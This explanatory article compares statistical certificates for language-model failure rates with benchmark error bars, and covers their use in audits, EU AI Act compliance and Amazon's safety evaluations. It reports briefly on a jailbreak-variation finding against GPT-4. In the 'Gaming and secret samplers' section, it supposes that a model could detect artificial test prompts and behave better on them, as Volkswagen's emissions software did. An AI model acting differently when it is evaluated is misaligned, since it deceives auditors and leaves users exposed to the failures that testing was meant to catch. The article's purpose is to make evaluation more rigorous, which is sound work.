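The abstract of the *Lumos* paper states that Qwen-VL produces "incorrect and unsafe responses with at least 90% probability" for right turns in the rain. It gives no confidence level or sample size, although the paper supplies most of the missing details. The table uses this result to show what a reader needs to interpret such a claim.

| Item | Right-turn certificate |
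|---|---|
| Exact system: model version, hidden instructions, settings, filters, tools and test dates | Qwen2-VL-7B, always taking the most probable token |
| Prompt distribution: support, weights and sampler | Simulated driver's views in heavy rain, all with a clear right turn |
| What counts as one draw | One image, one question and one answer |
| Checker and its error rates | Comparison with the known answer, "yes" |
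| Number of draws and failures, including missing responses | 200 draws, about 94% of them failures |
| Method, confidence level, and one or two sides | Clopper–Pearson, 95%, two-sided: 90–97% failures |
| Stopping rule | Number of draws set in the program |
| Number of certificates computed, and how the authors chose this one | One of 12, with the highest failure rate |
| What the result leaves out | Scenes where turning would cause a crash |

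A full version of the claim would be "With 95% confidence, in at least 90% of the rainy scenes this program generates, Qwen2-VL-7B, always taking the most probable token, wrongly answers that the car can't turn right."

A paper can state the limits of its guarantee briefly. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* does so in one sentence.

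## Is a certificate more than a benchmark score with an error bar?

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually the share of questions a model gets right, sometimes with an error bar, which is a confidence interval around that score. Benchmarks and certification both run a model on some prompts, count the failures and can report an interval, although the Illinois group presents certification as an alternative to benchmarks.

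### The case for certificates

In the LLMCert-B paper, Chaudhary and colleagues make three complaints about benchmarks:

- A benchmark lists its test cases one by one, so it can't cover the enormous number of prompts that might produce a biased response.
- A model may have seen a popular benchmark during training, which makes its score misleading.
- A benchmark score comes with no guarantee about prompts outside the benchmark.

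They argue that a certificate covers a huge set of prompts that a short program can describe, and that its bound extends to prompts nobody tested. In the abstract of their reading comprehension paper, they add that results from fixed test sets have "questionable reliability and generalizability". In the *Lumos* paper, Chaudhary and colleagues also argue that with ordinary evaluation scripts, each developer has to make sure the statistics are valid, whereas Lumos produces i.i.d. prompts by design.

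### The same calculation

A certificate's bound and a benchmark's error bar can be computed with the same formula. Bowyer and colleagues give a short program that computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for a benchmark score from the number of correct answers and the number of questions. Fifty correct answers out of 50 give the same interval as 50 clean draws in LLMCert-B. The formula does not depend on whether the 50 prompts came from a random sampler or a fixed list, or on how many other prompts the sampler could have produced.

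LLMCert-B's most striking result is that GPT-4 is vulnerable to random variations of a jailbreak that had almost no effect in its original form. This result also came mainly from testing variations of the attack, rather than from the method of computing the interval. Anyone could save the varied prompts as a benchmark and find the same weakness.

### Many possible prompts, little information

An LLMCert-B certificate tests 50 sets of prompts, far fewer than most benchmarks contain. Its advantage is that the sets are drawn at random, so they can represent prompts that nobody tested. But the 50 sets differ only in their prefixes, because each certificate starts from a single item in BOLD or DecodingTrust, which are both benchmarks. Drawing a conclusion about bias in general still requires generalising from those items, as with an ordinary benchmark score.

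A generated distribution can be very narrow even if it contains billions of prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in each template many times. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on 5,000 of these problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and compared their scores with the score on all 5,000.

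| Set of 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals that contain the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 points | 51% |

Variants of a template add little information because the model tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

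1 + (V − 1)ρ,

where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of about 7.7. If the templates are a random sample from a large population, 100 problems from ten templates tell a tester about as much about that population as 13 unrelated problems.

Drawing more variants from ten templates hardly helps, because the equivalent number of unrelated problems can never exceed 10/0.74, or about 13.5. A tester could draw a million prompts and certify the failure rate for those templates very precisely, but would learn almost nothing more about the model's failure rate on school mathematics in general. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only the ten templates.

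### Leaked questions

Leakage can make a benchmark score meaningless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. The models with the best scores are the ones that trained on that site, so the scores are reproducible but measure memory instead of coding ability.

A sampler with a large support avoids most of this problem because it rarely draws a prompt that the model has already seen. But the parts it combines could still be in the training data. LLMCert-B, for example, combines sentences from a public data set with jailbreaks from public lists, and a developer could train a model on both. A developer could also draw any number of prompts from a published sampler and train on them. This would lower the true failure rate on that distribution, and a new certificate would be correct, but the improvement might not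 extend to other prompts.

Benchmarks can reduce leakage without becoming certificates. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that tests models on data sets developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). GSM-Symbolic can also generate new problems from its templates. A secret data set loses its value once developers learn what is in it, and replacing it may be expensive, while a sampler can produce new prompts at almost no cost.

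### Benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population

A benchmark can guarantee something about other prompts if its questions are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population" and treats the score as an estimate of how well the model would do on all of it. For questions marked right or wrong, the paper's formula gives the Wald interval, a normal approximation whose standard error is computed from the score itself.

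Miller wanted to stop people reading too much into small differences between models. In his invented example, one model scores 83.6% and another 86.7% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 7.2 points in favour of the second model to 1.0 point in favour of the first, so the test doesn't show which is better.

Miller also adapted the formula for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

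Later researchers developed the idea of a larger population. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe HiBayES, a Bayesian method that models the nested structure of evaluations and pools information across related groups of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions.

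These two kinds of accuracy need different error bars. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The table applies this case to a benchmark of 500 questions.

| Responses per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
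| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 points |

Collecting more responses removes the uncertainty about these 500 questions, but not the uncertainty from having only 500. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence about their generalized accuracy is inconclusive, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out. Hsu and Shekhar's sequential tests, for example, target only benchmark accuracy.

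### Why the larger population is usually undefined

Miller's formula is valid if the questions are a random sample, but benchmark creators rarely draw one. *FrontierMath*, for example, contains around 300 problems that over 60 mathematicians helped create, according to Bowyer and colleagues. The population would have to be something like all the problems these mathematicians could have written, which nobody can sample at random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever items are easy to obtain.

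Readers can also take one benchmark score as an estimate for several populations. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. Its score might describe all tasks from those 12 projects, tasks from any Python project, or whatever a customer asks a coding assistant to do. The usual formula gives the same error bar in each case.

That error bar is too narrow for Python projects in general. Qiu found that differences between projects explain about 3.4% of the variation in a typical system's results. By the design effect formula, the 500 tasks are equivalent to at most about 210 independent ones, and the number is lower still because some projects contribute many more tasks than others. This correction assumes that the 12 projects are a random sample of Python projects. No formula can correct the error bar for customers' requests, because the benchmark may not include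 the kinds of task they need.

Benchmark authors can fix part of the problem by stating where their questions come from. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) advises evaluators to name a rule that generates the problems before the test, instead of treating a list of benchmarks as a population. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected problems and, if they didn't sample at random, to discuss how far their conclusions generalise.

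### What a certificate adds

A certificate covers a population of prompts that the tester defines before testing. Readers can check whether a particular prompt belongs to it and object if the definition leaves out something important. With an ordinary benchmark, they have to guess which population the prompts are meant to represent.

The tester can also draw new prompts whenever the model changes, but only if a program can write the prompts and a checker can mark the responses cheaply. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and experienced lawyers labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million. No sampler could produce such labels automatically, so certificates tend to cover simpler tasks than the most demanding benchmarks do.

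A third difference is that a certificate can give a pass-or-fail result, but only if the tester sets a limit in advance. Miller observes that a benchmark score usually means little except in comparison with other models' scores. A pharmacy that requires a failure rate of at most 2.5% can instead pass the chatbot if it fails on no more than six of 500 prompts. If the pharmacy chose the limit after seeing the results, the bound would still be correct, but the pharmacy could always choose a limit that the chatbot meets. Many published certificates, including those from the current version of LLMCert-B, report bounds without setting a limit.

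Finally, a certificate's confidence level holds for samples of any size, whereas Miller's Wald intervals can contain the true score much less often than stated when a benchmark is small. Clopper–Pearson intervals fix this for benchmarks too, but their guarantee requires independent draws. A certificate's sampler draws prompts independently, while a benchmark's user has to assume that the questions were drawn that way.

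A benchmark could also have all of these features if its designers defined a population, drew questions from it at random and published the sampler, and it would then be a certificate.

### Two tests of 500 prompts

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot always takes the most probable token, and the pharmacy tests it twice. The first test is a public benchmark of 500 questions about medicine doses, collected from web forums. The second uses 500 draws from the pharmacy's distribution of 20,000 prompts. The chatbot fails five times in each test, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.1% both times.

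| Claim | Benchmark | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot failed on 1% of the prompts in the test | Yes | Yes |
| With 95% confidence, it fails on at most 2.1% of a larger set of prompts | No, because the authors didn't draw the questions at random from a defined set | Yes, for the pharmacy's 20,000 prompts |
| With 95% confidence, it fails on at most 2.1% of customers' questions | No | No |

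The difference matters most after someone tries to fix the chatbot. Suppose the supplier blocks the five failing prompts from each test and changes nothing else. The chatbot now has no failures on the benchmark, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. But the chatbot is no safer on any other question. If 200 of the pharmacy's 20,000 prompts originally failed, 195 still do. A fresh sample of 500 would contain about five failures on average, with only a 0.7% chance of containing none.

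The benchmark may still be more useful if no one has tuned the chatbot to it. Real people wrote its questions, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that the pharmacy's templates lack. A chatbot that fails on 20% of the forum questions and 1% of the template prompts probably has a serious problem with customers, even though only the 1% figure comes with a valid bound on the failure rate over a larger set of prompts.

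### "Formal" and "guarantee"

Chaudhary and colleagues describe their statistical results as formal. They offer "formal guarantees" in the LLMCert-B paper and call their results "formal probabilistic quantitative certificates" in the abstract of the reading comprehension paper. In the *Lumos* paper, they call statistical certification with i.i.d. samples the only formal method they know of for certifying language model systems.

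Worst-case verification is stricter and requires a guarantee to be a proof about every input. By that standard, a certificate that a model fails on at most 1% of prompts is only strong evidence, because the true rate could be 1.1% and the sample lucky. The *Lumos* paper (Chaudhary et al.) recognises this distinction, calling BEAVER a "deterministic" verifier and its own method "statistical".

Two separate questions are involved, namely what the claim covers and how likely it is to be wrong:

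| Method | What the claim covers | Chance that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | Every input in a set | None, if the software is correct |
| Randomized smoothing | Every change to an image within a radius | Up to 0.1% in the ImageNet tests |
| BEAVER | The failure probability of one prompt | None, if the software is correct |
| Statistical certificate | The average failure rate over a distribution | Up to 5% at 95% confidence |

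The chance of error is the easier objection to answer, because extra draws reduce it quickly. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 draws without a failure at 95% confidence, and 1,375 if the tester wants the chance of error to be one in a million. However many draws the tester takes, the certificate still bounds only the average failure rate, so the model may fail on particular prompts. This is a better reason to be careful with the word "guarantee", since a reader who expects a proof may conclude that the model is safe against an attacker.

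A certificate can be called formal because its prompt distribution is exactly defined and a theorem limits how often its bounds are wrong. By the same argument, an error bar would be formal for any benchmark whose questions are a random sample from a defined pool. The least formal part of a certificate is usually the checker. The theorem is about sampling, so it can't establish that a bias detector recognises bias. *Lumos* (Chaudhary et al.) acknowledges that the properties people want from language models often come from human ethics, which isn't "inherently formal".

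## Certificates as evidence in audits and regulation

An auditor can use a certificate to pass or fail a system if someone has settled four things before the test: the highest acceptable failure rate, the distribution of inputs, who runs the test, and which changes to the system require retesting.

Who runs the test matters because a supplier can falsify a certificate by leaving out a few failed responses. An outside tester can detect large misreporting with a small sample. Suppose a supplier claims a failure rate of at most 1%, but the true rate is 10%. A fresh sample of 100 prompts will produce four or more failures 99% of the time, compared with at most 2% of the time if the claim is true. Smaller misreporting is harder to detect. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of four or more failures is only 35%.

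### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, divide the work between a public authority and the developer. The authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the domain, ε, which is the range of variations in wording, formatting or sensor noise that the system has to handle. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is at most δ. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents among drivers who obey the limit in exchange for mobility. On this view, neither engineers nor test results can settle the right value of δ.

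The authority also has to specify the probability of each prompt, because a domain only defines which prompts are possible. Suppose the pharmacy's domain allows up to two typing errors per prompt, and the chatbot fails on 5% of prompts with two errors and on no others. If 1% of customers make two errors, the failure rate is 0.05%. Sampling uniformly from the domain would give a rate of almost 5%, because nearly all the prompts in it contain two errors.

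Levy and Perl use weights when a system faces several kinds of difficulty. Their risk budget sets a failure limit for each condition, weights it by how often the condition occurs, and requires the total to stay below an overall limit δ. For example, a pharmacy with an overall limit of 0.5% could allow 0.1% on ordinary prompts, which make up 90% of use, and 4% on hard ones, for a total of 0.49%. Developers can use the budget to see which condition to fix, but it takes more testing. At 95% joint confidence, certifying both limits takes 3,688 ordinary prompts and 91 hard ones without a failure. Certifying a single limit of 0.5% at 95% confidence takes 598 prompts from the whole mixture without a failure.

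### RoMA and gRoMA

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing tools. *RoMA* (2021), by Levy and Guy Katz, introduced the first, which estimates how often small random changes to one input make a classifier fail:

1. RoMA makes many randomly changed copies of the input, such as a photograph, and runs the network on each.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
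3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, it rescales them and tests again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong label's score crosses the threshold for a failure.

gRoMA draws a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and runs RoMA on each. It then averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

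RoMA can estimate a failure rate even when no test fails because it fits a normal curve to the scores, whereas Clopper–Pearson relies on counting failures. Suppose RoMA tests 10,000 copies of a photograph and none fails. The wrong-label scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the failure threshold is 0.50. The threshold is four standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve gives a failure rate of about 0.003%. The Clopper–Pearson bound from the same copies is 0.03%.

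The lower figure depends on the normal curve fitting scores that the sample doesn't contain. If one copy in 10,000 also triggers an unrelated fault, the true rate is about 0.013%, four times RoMA's estimate. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example of the fault, in which case the normality test can't detect it. The Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.03% would still be correct.

gRoMA also omits some failures by design, because it starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. If a braking system misses 1% of pedestrians in unaltered images, those images never enter the calculation. Hoeffding's margin covers the random choice of images, but not errors in the individual RoMA estimates.

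### Why the tools fit language models badly

RoMA needs a confidence score for every wrong answer, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels provides but a chatbot that writes free text does not. Levy and Perl report that even when scores exist, random typing errors often produce scores that fail the normality test, with or without rescaling. They acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee in those cases.

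In a comparison with exhaustive counting, RoMA's estimates were close to the true figures. It estimated that a model stayed correct on 94.44% and 93.94% of misspelled inputs in two cases, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But failures were common in both cases, at 5% to 6%, so the comparison is weak evidence that RoMA estimates rare failures accurately. The second estimate also slightly understated the failure rate, which a valid upper bound should rarely do.

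When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either counting every input, which takes too much computation for large networks, or narrowing the domain until the scores become normal. Narrowing the domain undermines the separation between the two stages, because the authority is supposed to decide which inputs matter, but the developer would then drop the ones the tool can't handle. Levy and Perl would require the developer to list the uncertified parts, which helps only if the authority is willing to refuse approval because of them.

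A regulator could keep the first stage and replace RoMA with a Clopper–Pearson bound, which works on free text because it doesn't need scores. Levy and Perl list methods that don't assume a particular distribution as a priority for future research on language models.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate, as Levy and Perl observe. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must choose the thresholds before testing. A certificate with a limit fixed in advance would fit this requirement well.

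Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, present software that turns the Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks. They point out that any pass-or-fail check for Article 15 needs a number that isn't in the law, and their software records each chosen number with its justification. It derives the robustness limit from the provider's own past performance and a minimum based on the state of the art. Without the minimum, a provider with a poor system would get an easy target.

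The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Levy and Perl also cite legal scholars who object that providers will largely certify themselves.

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models extra duties if they train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but this threshold measures training computation, not model behavior. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in 2025, lets developers define which risks they will accept. NIST's 2026 statistical guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable failure rate. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, covers who may carry out audits and would require AI auditors to register with the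 state.

### Why testing can't establish one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and borrow a limit from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in 10^9 hours. They describe the steps for certifying the system but report no measurements. They say the developer can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. For a limit of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even with no failures. A computer testing a billion images a second would need 73 years. Clopper–Pearson would require 4.6 billion images with no failures. The tester would also have to convert the failure rate per image into a rate per hour, and a camera produces many images every second.

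Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the aviation figure. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers how long a test would have to run. A 95% bound requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. The paper also argues that combining several independently written programs, each much less reliable than the figure requires, does not avoid the problem. The reliability calculation for the combination assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming this would take as much testing as the original claim.

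Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If a tester starts with no strong belief about the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

For s = t this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another thousand. Similarly, with a uniform prior, a chatbot that passes 299 randomly drawn prompts has about a 50% chance of passing the next 299.

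Aviation authorities don't rely on sampling tests to certify software. The aviation software standard, DO-178, sets rules for how developers specify, write, trace and check programs. The good record of certified aircraft software, which Levy and Perl cite in support of numerical limits, is therefore evidence for strict engineering rather than for certification by sampling.

A large chatbot service has far more data than an aircraft manufacturer. At a billion prompts a day, it would collect the 3 billion draws needed for a one-in-a-billion bound in three days. The checker would then be the obstacle, because if it wrongly flagged one good response in 10,000, people would have to review 300,000 false alarms, and if it missed a failure, the bound would be invalid. The service would also have to leave the model unchanged during the test, while users were exposed to any failures.

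### When to repeat the test

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Paul and Nandy show how a system can get much worse without clearly triggering that requirement. In their example, a company rebuilds the document index that a credit advice chatbot searches for its answers. The model's weights stay the same, so the change doesn't clearly count as substantial, but the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. If the company had originally found 20 failures in 500 sampled prompts, its certificate would give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. A repeat test with 500 new prompts would find about 45 failures, or 9%.

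Paul and Nandy propose specific triggers for reassessment, including changes to a system's document index, hidden instructions, fine-tuning or pattern of outputs. Smaller changes would start an automatic test within four hours, more serious ones would start a human review within 48 hours, and a newly detected capability would require a full reassessment. Levy and Perl would repeat certification after any material update or change of domain, with fresh samples but the same δ and ε. Users can change even if the company does nothing, so a certificate should also have an expiry date. Some companies already limit what their safety documents cover. For example, the AWS service card for Nova 2 Lite applies only to the release current on 2 December 2025.

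Repeat tests also give a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose a system's true failure rate is just over the 1% limit, and the developer resubmits it with a trivial change after every failed test. The system has almost a 5% chance of passing each test of 299 prompts, so its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. A regulator can limit this by counting attempts and halving the allowed chance of a wrongful pass each time, starting from 2.5%. The total chance of a wrongful pass then never exceeds 5%. Passing would take 368 prompts without a failure on the first attempt and 988 on the tenth.

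### Gaming and secret samplers

Even with a fixed limit and a fixed number of attempts, a developer can prepare for the test by training on prompts from a public sampler. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't help if every test reuses them, because a tester who sends prompts to a company's servers has to assume the company can read them.

Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, in *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, describe how an outside firm, Chatterbox Labs, tested Amazon's Nova models while Amazon was still building them. Testing during development can reveal problems early, but a final certificate then needs new prompts, because the developer may have adjusted the model in response to the earlier results.

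A regulator could publish the limit, the checker and a general description of the inputs, and keep the exact sampler secret. Outsiders then can't check whether the sampler matches the description, or whether the regulator changed it after seeing the results. The regulator can solve the second problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the sampler's code before the test. When the regulator later releases the code, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. The next test then needs a new sampler built from the same description.

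Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the model or its operator can recognise it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected laboratory conditions and turned the pollution controls up. A language model might similarly behave better on prompts that look artificial, and then the certified failure rate would be correct for the sampled prompts but lower than the rate in real use.

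The total variation distance between test prompts and real ones limits how well a model can tell them apart. If it sees one prompt, equally likely to come from the test or from a user, it can guess the source correctly at most

(1 + TV) / 2

of the time. This is 55% if the distance is 10 percentage points and 95% if it is 90. Template prompts probably resemble the second case, and prompts drawn from recent logs the first. Long conversations and simulated workplaces for agents give a model more clues than single prompts. Tests should also go through ordinary customer accounts, because an operator can recognise a tester's account however natural the prompts are.

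### A certificate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate can support one step. Suppose the pharmacy wants to show that its chatbot will give customers at most ten wrong doses a year. It expects 10,000 questions about doses, and a certificate bounds the share of wrong doses at 1%, which allows up to 100 wrong doses a year. A separate filter blocks wrong doses before customers see them, and a second test shows that it misses at most 5%. Together, the two bounds allow at most five a year.

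Each number depends on something the certificate doesn't establish. The pharmacy needs evidence that the sampled questions resemble its customers' questions, that the checker recognises wrong doses, and that there will be about 10,000 questions. It also has to measure whether the filter's 5% miss rate holds for wrong doses from this chatbot, because the filter may miss the subtle errors the chatbot tends to make. If each bound has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

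A safety case also needs evidence from people who search for failures, since a good average can hide poor performance on some group of inputs, as Zhou and colleagues found with clinical notes. For severe harms, the question is often whether the model can help at all, in which case one successful attempt by an expert is more informative than a rate.

### Amazon's published practice

Apart from the one document that the *Lumos* paper cites as evidence of industrial adoption, Amazon's publications mainly show that the company supports the research. In a post on Amazon's science site, Wang and colleagues say that the C3LLM code is open source and that they hope researchers in industry and academia will use it. The post doesn't mention any role for certificates in Amazon's release decisions.

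Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above stated risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The thresholds are capabilities described in words, such as enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical or biological weapon, rather than failure rates. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied them using benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse the model, and a study with nearly 800 participants that measured how much the model helps people plan an attack. The paper doesn't mention a statistical certificate.

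The outside reviewers had different degrees of independence. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, ran the study of participants and found that the model improved the planning of radiological attacks, though not enough to cross the overall threshold. Amazon then added filters and monitoring, but Krishna and colleagues do not describe repeating the study with these in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether the model could automate AI research. It based its conclusion mainly on test transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied.

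Interval estimates would have made some benchmark results easier to interpret. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.49 and Nova Premier scored 0.48, a difference of one question. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for Nova 2.0 Lite's score runs from about 0.39 to 0.59. Krishna and colleagues used the highest score among the model's three reasoning settings, which is cautious here because a high score indicates danger. In a certificate of good behavior, using the best of the three scores would make the model look safer than it is.

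AWS recommends another statistical guarantee, conformal prediction, to customers in finance. This method makes a classifier return a set of labels that contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%, provided live inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set it up. It controls the output of a classifier in use but doesn't certify a language model's failure rate.

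Singh said in a university news story about the Illinois project (Adams 2024, *Keeping chatbots free of biases*) that the AI industry relied on small sets of benchmark inputs to evaluate safety. Amazon's January 2026 report on Nova 2.0 Lite still relies on benchmarks, alongside expert testing. Amazon may use certificates internally, but these documents show only that it funds the research, helps write it and publishes the tools.
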